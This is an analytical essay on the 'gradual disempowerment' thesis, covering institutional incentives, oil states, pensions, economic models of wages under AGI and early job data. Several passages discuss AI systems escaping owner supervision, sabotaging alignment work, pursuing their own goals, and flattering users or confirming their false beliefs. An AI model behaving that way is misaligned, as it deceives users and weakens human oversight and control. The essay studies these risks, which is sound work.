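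To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. They could not establish why. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but a new model should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise was gradual. Users talked more about risky subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. The people who rate conversations may have changed as well. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of those rated even if they are no more common overall.

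Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. Some later regretted sending messages that an assistant had written for them. But most who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them showed no regret in the conversation. If users don't notice the harm, the company can't learn about it from their ratings.

Other evidence suggests that people keep using AI because they feel more capable with it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most participants felt that AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to act meaningfully on the world around them. One repaired a door, another left an unfaithful boyfriend, and a flight attendant became a DJ. One woman's chatbot repeatedly promised to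 finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her leave a religious cult.

These choices, made by people who seem to know what they want, count against the idea that chatbot users passively surrender control of their lives. But Beacock and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, measured how capable people felt, not what they could do. They also recruited only daily users, so the sample excluded people who had given up on AI. The participants' tolerance of errors weakens the common optimistic argument that users will abandon systems that let them down.

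The two studies are compatible, because someone can feel more capable while a chatbot confirms a false belief. Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives reported the largest gains in agency, and *Who's in Charge?* found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with vulnerable users. The same people might therefore feel the greatest benefit and run the greatest risk, though neither study followed individuals for long enough to test this.

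Neither result is much evidence about control of institutions. Beacock and colleagues' participants seldom felt more able to shape large systems, and one German participant described feeling powerless about AI's effect on society. A person may manage her own life better with AI while the benefits office becomes harder for anyone to correct.

### Whether there was any control to lose

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" No one planned the Industrial Revolution, and no voter has ever steered the world economy. Cowen also points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, yet societies rarely unite to exploit individuals. He likewise thinks that if there are many competing AI systems and human ownership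 is widespread, "checks and balances forever" is far more likely than worldwide collusion among the systems.

His point about collusion is a stronger reason to doubt a takeover than to doubt premise 3. The benefits office lost control because of one faulty update and a shortage of assessors, without any collusion. Checks and balances can stop any one system from dominating, but they don't ensure that people can correct the systems they have. Two rival suppliers may limit each other's power while both sell software that no official understands.

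His question about the past is harder. A minister in 1980 could not check 400,000 claims either. She relied on thousands of caseworkers, most of whom she never met, and many of their decisions were arbitrary. If control means that someone understands and directs the whole, hardly any large institution has ever been under control. Premise 3 needs a more modest comparison. The minister in 1980 could send an experienced assessor to examine a doubtful file, and a caseworker who received an absurd instruction could object. The office was full of people who could notice problems and judge them, even if they often failed to.

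One reply, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that institutions have needed people's cooperation. There is some historical support for this. When soldiers occupied Berlin in March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, civil servants refused to work for him, workers went on strike, and he gave up within days. An automated administration might have carried on without their cooperation.

Institutions that need people's cooperation can often still ignore their wishes. Colonial governments depended on local clerks, soldiers and labourers who had no say in policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme also needed officials to run it, and it continued for years although some of them objected. When enough people refused to cooperate, they could sometimes block an institution, but they could seldom decide what it should do instead.

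Cowen is therefore right that humanity has never controlled its own course in any strong sense. People in different places have been able, though not reliably, to notice mistakes and refuse to go along with them. Automation could remove even that ability, one office at a time, if no one succeeds the people who now do the work.

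## Whether institutions serve people only because they need them

Colonial governments needed local clerks and soldiers but ignored their wishes, so being useful to an institution does not guarantee good treatment. The second half of premise 3 is that people who stop being useful to an institution will be treated worse. Testing this requires looking at people whom institutions hardly need, such as most citizens of the richest oil states and nearly everyone who draws a pension.

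### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues set out their case in six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems shape humanity's future. At present they satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
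3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment may weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If the systems become much less aligned, especially all together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so badly that they cannot keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

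People achieve *explicit alignment* on purpose, for instance by voting out a government. *Implicit alignment* doesn't require them to intend it. For example, a government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, even if none of them has asked for it. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

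The third claim matters most here, and it applies to explicit alignment too. An election result takes effect only because officials act on it and soldiers do not stop them. A president who needed neither officials nor soldiers could lose an election and stay in office. The fourth claim would hold even in a country that still needed everyone. A gambling company may already make much of its money from addicts, and an AI system could find and tempt them more efficiently than marketing staff, some of whom have moral qualms about doing so.

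In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agrees with the paper but thinks its first claim overstates how well present institutions serve people. He writes that they often serve people terribly, and that people get by because modern economies produce enough to make up for it. He adds that dictators have repeatedly escaped their subjects' control, although they still had to keep those subjects alive and able to work and fight.

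### What institutions get from people

Taxes are the simplest example of implicit alignment. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $300,000 in extra taxes from her. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for her schooling. If machines took over the work she would have done and she paid only $20,000 in extra taxes, that government would lose $80,000 on her, so it would stop paying for schooling like hers. A government that feared her parents' votes, or wanted children to learn for their own sake, might still pay.

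More generally, the people who run an institution have a reason to serve others if

contribution + pressure + concern > cost.

*Contribution* is what people provide by working, fighting and paying taxes. *Pressure* is what they can force institutions to do through votes, courts, strikes or revolt. *Concern* is how much those in charge care about them. The three can't be measured in a common unit, but the inequality shows where the two sides disagree. AI could reduce contribution almost to nothing. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the pressure would disappear too, and their critics have to show that enough pressure or concern would remain.

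Soldiers both contribute to the state and can put pressure on it. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies around the First World War increased their top rates of income tax far more than countries which did not. They explain this by a widespread feeling that if ordinary men had to risk their lives, the rich should also make a sacrifice. Nobody could make that demand if drones did the fighting, because ordinary men would no longer be risking their lives. Officials can also put pressure on a government by refusing to work for it, as Berlin's civil servants did during Kapp's coup in 1920.

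Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxation and representation matters less than the paper suggests. In his view, ordinary people have little influence even now, and what they have depends mainly on their ability to rebel or stop working. If he is right, a government could keep taxing people's incomes and still lose its reasons to listen to them.

Culture is the least obvious of the paper's examples. Until now, ideas have spread through people, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If machines write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if its believers did badly.

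In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers this one of the paper's best points but is not convinced that culture would turn against people. He argues that people with money would still decide which cultural products succeed, that those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and that others would copy the people who were flourishing. The decline in smoking gives his argument some support. More than 40 per cent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, compared with little more than 10 per cent today. But that decline took about 60 years, and lung cancer is easier to recognise than a gradual loss of judgment.

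### How trouble spreads between systems

People might try to protect their jobs through laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist, because companies that gain from replacing workers also gain from influencing politicians and the public. Each success brings in more money to spend on further influence. As people lose influence over the economy, they can thus also lose influence over the state and culture, which can lead to laws that favour further automation.

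The usual answer to lost wages is redistribution: a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a monthly income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people more dependent on the state. A worker who quarrels with her employer can look for another, but someone who lives on a state payment would have to emigrate. The government would meanwhile depend on the AI companies for its revenue.

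Alaska has tried redistribution on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,000 to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But the next governor won in 2018 after promising full dividends, and in 2022 each recipient got almost $3,300. The cut shows how quickly a government can reduce such a payment, and the recovery suggests that voters can press a government to restore it. Few Alaskans lived on the dividend alone, however, and the state still needed them to work.

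In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that discussions of this problem tend to be circular. When he asks how people will earn a living, people tell him the state will redistribute income. When he asks why it would, they say voters or social norms will make it do so, and when he doubts that, they point to people's economic power. He compares this to a shell game, in which a swindler moves a pea between cups so that it is never under the one the player is watching. By "flinches" he means moments when people see the problem and turn to an easier one.

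The complaint is fair when someone defends each system by relying on another they haven't examined. But systems can support one another. People can use their votes to protect their incomes, and their incomes to pay for campaigns and lawyers that protect their votes. Kulveit and colleagues have shown how such an arrangement could collapse once several parts weaken together, but not how much weakening it would take.

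### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people's work. Political scientists call them *rentier states* because their income is mostly rent from a natural resource, usually oil. These states are the closest thing to a historical test of the view held by Kulveit and colleagues, who briefly mention them as evidence. If implicit alignment matters as much as the paper claims, governments that can do without taxpayers should be less answerable to them.

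The political scientist Michael Ross found such a pattern in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less of a say. They can also afford more police and soldiers. Oil wealth also may not bring the education and new kinds of work that have helped people elsewhere to organise.

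Only the explanation about taxes and spending is close to implicit alignment. The explanation about police and soldiers instead leaves rulers dependent on people in one respect, because they still need the thousands of guards they hire. An AI-run security service might remove that need too, so reasoning from oil states could lead us to underestimate the danger.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil was the cause, because comparisons between countries can mislead. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they found oil, so their present governments are weak evidence of what oil did to them. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and checked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They also compared these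 countries' progress towards democracy with that of neighbours with few resources, in case oil had held it back. Overall, they found no harmful effect, and in many tests resource income went with slightly more democracy.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long time span hid a change in who profited from oil. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil hindered moves to democracy after that change, but not before it.

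This reply is persuasive, because oil cannot free a government from relying on its taxpayers while a foreign company keeps the profits. It also limits how far the evidence applies to AI, since a government that failed to tax AI companies would not resemble a rentier state. It might be poor and dependent on the companies, which would be a different problem.

Even on Ross's side of the dispute, most of the evidence is that oil helps dictatorships last. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969. It put the revenue into a fund under public control and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Venezuela kept competitive elections for about 40 years while living on oil, at a time when several of its neighbours were dictatorships. It later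 became an autocracy while still living on oil.

Norway shows that institutions built before the oil money arrived can survive it, but not how a government behaves when it no longer needs its people. In recent years the oil fund has paid for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, so much of the rest has to come from workers and the companies that employ them. Norway also needs its teachers, nurses and soldiers. An AI economy might make all of these people unnecessary, which oil has not done in any country.

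In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the work in private companies. Citizens pay no income tax, receive free education and health care, and can usually get a government job. The foreign builders and cleaners have far fewer rights than citizens, though they should be better off if institutions served people in proportion to how much they needed them. The ruling family may need the citizens' loyalty, or feel bound to them by kinship and tradition, but it does not need their labour very much. Qatar counts against the prediction that people who contribute little will soon lose their comforts. It fits the prediction about influence better, because Qatari citizens, though rich, have very little power over their government.

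### People who do not work

Rich democracies also support many people who will never work again. On average they spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions. Retired people pay less in tax than the state spends on them, so implicit alignment alone would not explain this support.

Part of the explanation is that retired people vote. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell describes how Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people one of the country's most active political groups. It gave them income, free time and a benefit to defend. When the Reagan administration proposed cuts for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected them by 96 votes to none. This is a good reply to the fear that redistribution must weaken its recipients, since Social Security made retirees politically stronger.

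Poor single mothers on welfare fared worse. Many of them did not work either, and their programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, cost far less than Social Security. But they voted less than pensioners and had fewer allies, and in 1996 Congress replaced the programme with one that imposed time limits and work requirements. Economic usefulness explains the difference poorly, since the mothers were raising future workers and the pensioners were not. Political pressure and sympathy explain it better. Most voters expected to grow old, and they believed that pensioners had earned their money.

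That belief may depend on work after all. Pensioners had paid contributions for decades, and younger workers supported them partly because they wanted the same treatment later. A generation that had never worked could not point to past contributions, and there might be no younger workers to sympathise with it. Support for people with severe lifelong disabilities is better evidence of concern, because many of them have never worked and they are too few to decide elections.

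The history of disability also includes an extreme example of what can happen without such concern. Between January 1940 and August 1941, Nazi officials murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, after propaganda that presented them as a useless expense. Hitler halted this part of the programme after protests by relatives and clergy, including the Bishop of Münster, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means. The victims had almost no power of their own, and any protection they got came from other Germans, whose support the regime needed during the war.

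These cases suggest that votes, law and sympathy can protect a minority who contribute little, so they do not support the strong claim that institutions serve people *only* because they need them. They do not show whether the same things would protect everyone if nobody contributed much, because in every case most of the people who voted, sympathised or protested were still useful to the state.

### Whether AIs would have to collude

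Cowen doubts worldwide collusion partly because of what he already sees. In his Marginal Revolution post, he writes that AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude much with each other, and that rich people do not collude much either, especially across borders. He also expects many people to own AI, partly because developers were copying DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for very little money.

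Mowshowitz answers that the paper's argument does not depend on collusion. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI could disempower people without any coordinated attempt to gain power, if many separate decision-makers faced the same incentives. For example, some small towns have lost all their bank branches because each bank looked at its own costs and decided to close its branch, not because the banks conspired against the inhabitants. According to Mowshowitz, people are the ones who would need to coordinate, which he thinks would be very hard. He adds that competition between AI systems would make people's survival less likely, because then not even the AI systems would be in charge.

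The reply succeeds against Cowen's main point, since rivalry between suppliers protects only people who have something to offer them. A bank competes for customers with money and has no reason to compete for anyone else. Cowen's remark about ownership is a stronger objection. If most people owned a share of the AI economy, companies would compete for their business even if nobody needed their work. Mowshowitz expects many AI systems to become independent of their owners, because an owner who sets a system free to pursue a goal will outcompete one who supervises it. Davidson's essay shows that this does not follow, because an owner can leave a system alone to make money and still keep the money, provided the law continues to protect her property.

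### If every AI served its user

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, raised a more difficult objection when Kulveit and colleagues presented their paper on LessWrong, an online forum. He thinks gradual disempowerment would not become an existential threat if developers learned to make an AI system faithfully serve one particular person, which he and others call *single-single alignment*.

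His reasoning starts with the people who have power now. A president, board member or large shareholder with such an AI can ask it what will happen if she reorganises her institution in a certain way. If it predicts that she will lose all her power, she will choose a different arrangement out of self-interest, without needing to be generous or coordinate with anyone. She might still let the AI make every decision, as long as it does so on her behalf and she chooses how to spend the proceeds. If a few organisations escaped their owners' control anyway, other people could use the courts or their votes to contain them.

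Greenblatt denies that *all* humans would lose power if each AI did what its user wanted. He does not claim that ordinary people would do well. He thinks it quite possible that a few people would use AI to seize power, and he worries about that.

Kulveit replied that even very powerful people have less freedom than this assumes. A chief executive or prime minister pursues some personal aims and tries not to harm shareholders or citizens too badly, but she also responds to outside pressures and does what the institution needs to grow or survive. In return she gets power, money and status. Kulveit thinks most of this bargain is unconscious. People who put the company's needs first are the ones who become chief executives, so if an AI told one of them that full automation would leave her successors with nothing to decide, she might still sincerely conclude that the company needs it.

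The British monarchy is a partial example. Its kings and queens had capable advisers and strong reasons to keep their power, yet they gradually gave it up, often because they needed Parliament's money or support. The monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708. Greenblatt could fairly answer that the power went to other people, and that his argument implies exactly this.

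Kulveit also replied that today's AI systems are not aligned to individuals, and that nobody seems to be seriously trying to make them so. A chatbot on an airline's website works for the airline. OpenAI's published rules for its models put the company's own instructions above those of the businesses that build on them, and the businesses' instructions above the user's. There are good reasons for this, since a perfectly loyal assistant would also help a poisoner. But Greenblatt's argument then depends on a kind of AI that developers may choose not to offer to most people. Another reply describes a hypothetical citizen whose AI warns her that only a massive reform of the government can keep people in control. The AI then says it cannot help her destabilise the government and offers her mental health advice instead.

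This answer is weaker for the most powerful people, who can pay for systems that serve them. Greenblatt's argument requires only that some of them do. He also thought ordinary honest advice would be enough to warn them. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, doubted that they would have time to act on it, because competitors who let AI decide immediately would overtake them. He added that leaders may *feel* powerful while they hand over more and more decisions. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument was not conclusive, since the combined side effects of everyone pursuing power separately could in principle leave them all with almost none. But he had not seen a plausible account of how that would happen.

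In a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, another of the paper's authors said the central uncertainty was whether shared problems become easier or harder to solve when everybody gets smarter at once. Two states in an arms race might use brilliant AI diplomats to reach an agreement, or the diplomats might think of new threats and commitments that made agreement impossible. He compared people with monkeys that live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but the other humans grow richer and keep bidding for the land, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell.

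The comparison assumes that the monkeys' representatives cannot earn as much as their rivals. But faithful AI representatives might be as capable as any other AI system, so their owners need not fall behind. One commenter went further and argued that AI that works as an extension of its user, like an artificial leg, would solve the problem directly. Researchers call a related property *corrigibility*, which the commenter admitted was still a concept and far from a technical plan.

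### Everyone, or everyone except a few

Davidson's essay comes close to Greenblatt's position and clarifies the remaining disagreement. He accepts that states will have less incentive to look after citizens whose work has lost its value. He finds the paper's mechanism much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while those who own capital or control AI keep theirs. Nobody would have to plot a coup, because the powerful could let markets and politics take their course.

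Davidson does not believe that the process would take power from the most powerful people. A few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, each of these leaders could get a truthful warning from a superintelligent assistant, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough, and he did not calculate the factor of ten.

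Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might look after their interests better than they do. He may be concerned with how well people's interests are served, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether people keep control. A pensioner is well served by an AI guardian that spends her money wisely, but if she cannot dismiss it, she depends on it continuing to do so.

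He thinks the paper's scenario is most plausible if AI is neither hostile nor fully trustworthy, and he doubts that this middle state would last. Millions of AI systems would work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Each generation would be better aligned than the last if the systems were trustworthy enough to make progress. Systems that sabotaged the work would instead pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. But he allows for a third possibility, that people could make AI systems truthful and choose not to.

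Davidson then builds the strongest version of the scenario he can. About 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. Systems that sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own turn out to be more profitable, so people who use them get ahead. These people come to believe that the systems deserve a share of the world's resources. They prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term risk, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. A minority asks for the truth and gets it, but its share of wealth and influence keeps shrinking. Davidson says he found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

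The scenario weakens Greenblatt's argument at an important point, because good advice protects only people who want to hear it. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence that users do not always want it, since they gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. It is unclear whether heads of government would be as easy to please. Some rulers have surrounded themselves with flatterers, but others have built intelligence services to tell them unwelcome facts.

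### What each side would have to show

Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that public pressure and concern for people would stop working once institutions no longer needed people's contributions. Oil states suggest that governments with other sources of money can resist demands for democracy, but Norway and the politics of pensions suggest that established voters can keep their influence. No country has ever been able to do without its people's work, so history cannot settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues also do not explain in detail how the last powerful humans would lose control if their AI systems served them faithfully. They would need to do so to show that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, but not to show that most people would lose influence.

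Greenblatt and Davidson have not established that AI systems will serve individuals faithfully, or that leaders will ask them the right questions and accept the answers. Even if all of that came true, it would protect the people who are powerful at the time. A nurse or a bus driver would need her own representative, and that representative would need votes, property or something else to bargain with.

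Some evidence on the second half of premise 3 will appear before machines can do everyone's work. Governments that come to draw much of their revenue from AI companies will still depend on wage taxes to different degrees. If those that depend on them least begin to postpone elections, cut benefits or ignore court rulings, and had not done so before, that half of the premise will have better support than the evidence from oil states provides. If they treat their citizens much as other governments do through several recessions and changes of leadership, the premise will look doubtful, at least for countries where people could already vote their governments out.

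## Whether people would keep their income and property

The Qatari state hardly needs its citizens' work, but they live well because they share in the income from oil and gas. If AI systems did most of the work everywhere, how well people lived would likewise depend on how wages changed and who owned the systems.

### Pay and the labour share

The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for their work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays its workers 60, so that the labour share is 60 per cent. If machines raise output to 1,000 while pay stays at 60, the share falls to 6 per cent, though no worker is poorer. If pay doubled to 120, the share would still fall to 12 per cent.

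Pay determines whether people can live on their work, but the labour share is a better measure of their bargaining power. If the machines in the larger economy could run without people, a general strike would reduce its output by only about 6 per cent, roughly as much as a bad recession.

The economist Philip Trammell writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that, in almost any economic model, full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce the labour share. Total pay is output multiplied by the labour share, so it could rise or fall. The models below differ mainly in what they assume to be scarce.

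### Workers priced in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power keeps growing and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a *bottleneck*, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as live performance, is *supplementary*. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the rest.

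From then on, a worker is worth at most the computing power needed to replace her. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power that would replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit. Pay is *A* × *H*, and the labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). With *A* at 1 and *H* at 60, raising *Q* from 40 to 940 gives exactly the figures above. More computers make the economy larger but add nothing to pay.

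Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10^54. Today's total, by his figures, is about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold.

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on Restrepo's paper, questions whether such growth will last. Ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. Automation could therefore be possible decades before it is cheap enough to replace most workers.

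Restrepo also argues that AGI could not make workers as a group poorer. The argument supposes that a small cross-section of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before AGI. If the move raised total output, a competitive economy would already have made it. The workers must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it.

The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AI economy for that land, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, but that would not help a tenant. Thompson and colleagues also object that the proof compares full automation with none, so it does not show that workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation.

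Individual workers could lose even if total pay rose. A translator's pay includes a premium for the tasks that computers cannot yet do, and she loses that premium once computers can do all of them. Restrepo expects pay to change gradually if computing power is the main limit on automation, and to fall suddenly if the main limit is the invention of better methods.

Physical work might be an exception. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks are much harder to automate than mental ones, and finds that labour's share of income can then stay above zero however much computing power grows. Plumbers and nurses would keep some bargaining power until robots could replace them at a reasonable cost.

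### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give more attention to the years before full automation. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Automating more tasks pushes wages down, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining ones. But automation also makes the economy richer, and the extra investment in buildings and machines makes the remaining human work more valuable.

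| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise at about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then few | Collapse, then begin to grow again around year nine |

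The results depend on how many very hard tasks there are. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough of them left for people to do, but if machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

Wages also depend on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until 9 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Beyond that, investment cannot keep pace and wage growth slows. Above 18 per cent, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level and stay there. Trammell disputes that anyone can calculate the wage level under full automation, because he says one can extrapolate from today's economy in different ways and get almost any wage.

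He does accept that wages could collapse, and describes how this could happen without any shortage of land. Investors now pay for offices, lorries and tools because workers need them. If data centres that need no workers earned higher returns, investors would fund those instead, and people would have to work with less and less equipment.

A society could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines were able to do everything. But voters or customers would have to keep insisting on a human even when a machine was cheaper and perhaps better.

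### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to keep well-paid work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work it does best relative to the others. In an example from the economics blogger Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. An AI system could provide an appointment worth $1,000, but the same computing power could do engineering worth $2,000. The two produce more value if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI is the better doctor.

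In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett replies that comparative advantage guarantees people something to do but not a wage they can live on. If five hours of the doctor's time can replace one unit of computing power, she can never charge more per hour than a fifth of what that unit costs. Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit as society grows richer, which would raise her pay as well. In Restrepo's model, both the value of AI's time and her pay level off.

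Smith himself says only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible. They depend on a limit that applies to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of chips. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and human care that became more valuable in other uses, so their numbers fell once motor vehicles arrived. If energy were the limit on AI, the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until other people could not afford fuel or food.

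Smith thinks governments would prevent this, and he favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use. That is a reasonable policy, but it means people would depend on political protection as well as the market, and premise 3 casts doubt on that protection.

### Land, energy and food

Barnett's argument for very low wages starts from a standard formula:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

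Here *A* stands for technology, *L* for labour, *K* for capital such as factories, and *W* for land. If AI systems can replace workers in every job, adding AI systems has the same effect as adding workers. People can build more AI systems and factories, but not more land.

The size of the effect depends on *c*, land's share of income. If *c* is 0.1 and both labour and capital grow a hundredfold, wages fall by about 37 per cent. An improvement in technology of about 60 per cent would cancel that. Trammell considers the effect weak, at least in an economy not too different from today's, because natural resources now earn only a small part of income. Korinek and Suh also use a share of a tenth, but assume no improvement in technology apart from automation. They find that wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

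Barnett argues that technology must eventually stop improving. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. Once progress ends, adding more machines lowers wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and labour became scarce again. AI systems would remove that floor, since they don't need food and could replace the people who starved.

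Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He does not derive either number from the formula. The physical limits he describes do not support the 20-year figure, because he thinks they are still far away. That figure depends more on AI systems multiplying faster than the factories and railways they would need.

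### What the job figures show so far

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use the American payroll company ADP's records of millions of workers up to June 2026. They find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the whole economy. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

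The 19 per cent is the gap in young workers' employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of them who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for instance, a 19 per cent gap would put the exposed ones at about 89. The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. A New York Fed analysis found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

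The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) notes that the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 is still only a little over 5 per cent. These figures make it unlikely that AI explains most of the weak market for young workers. AI could still have had a smaller effect in particular occupations, and a gap that was still widening in 2026 is hard to explain by a single shock in 2022.

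Labour's share of income was falling long before chatbots were widely used. In American business it fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things, so a further fall of a point or two would not show that AI was responsible.

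None of this yet confirms or refutes the long-run claim, because the models' predictions for the early years are similar. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so one would expect a healthy labour market now whether or not the claim is true. A weak job market for beginners could also be temporary.

A clearer sign would be a fall of several percentage points in labour's share of income within a few years while economic growth sharply accelerated, since the AGI scenarios include both. The case would be stronger if experienced workers also began to fall behind and their pay did not recover. If AI did most office tasks and workers' pay still kept up with output, the models in which wages collapse would look doubtful, at least until robots could also do physical work.

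### If people own the machines

A collapse in wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also have other income, such as returns on investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but they are right to distinguish wages from income.

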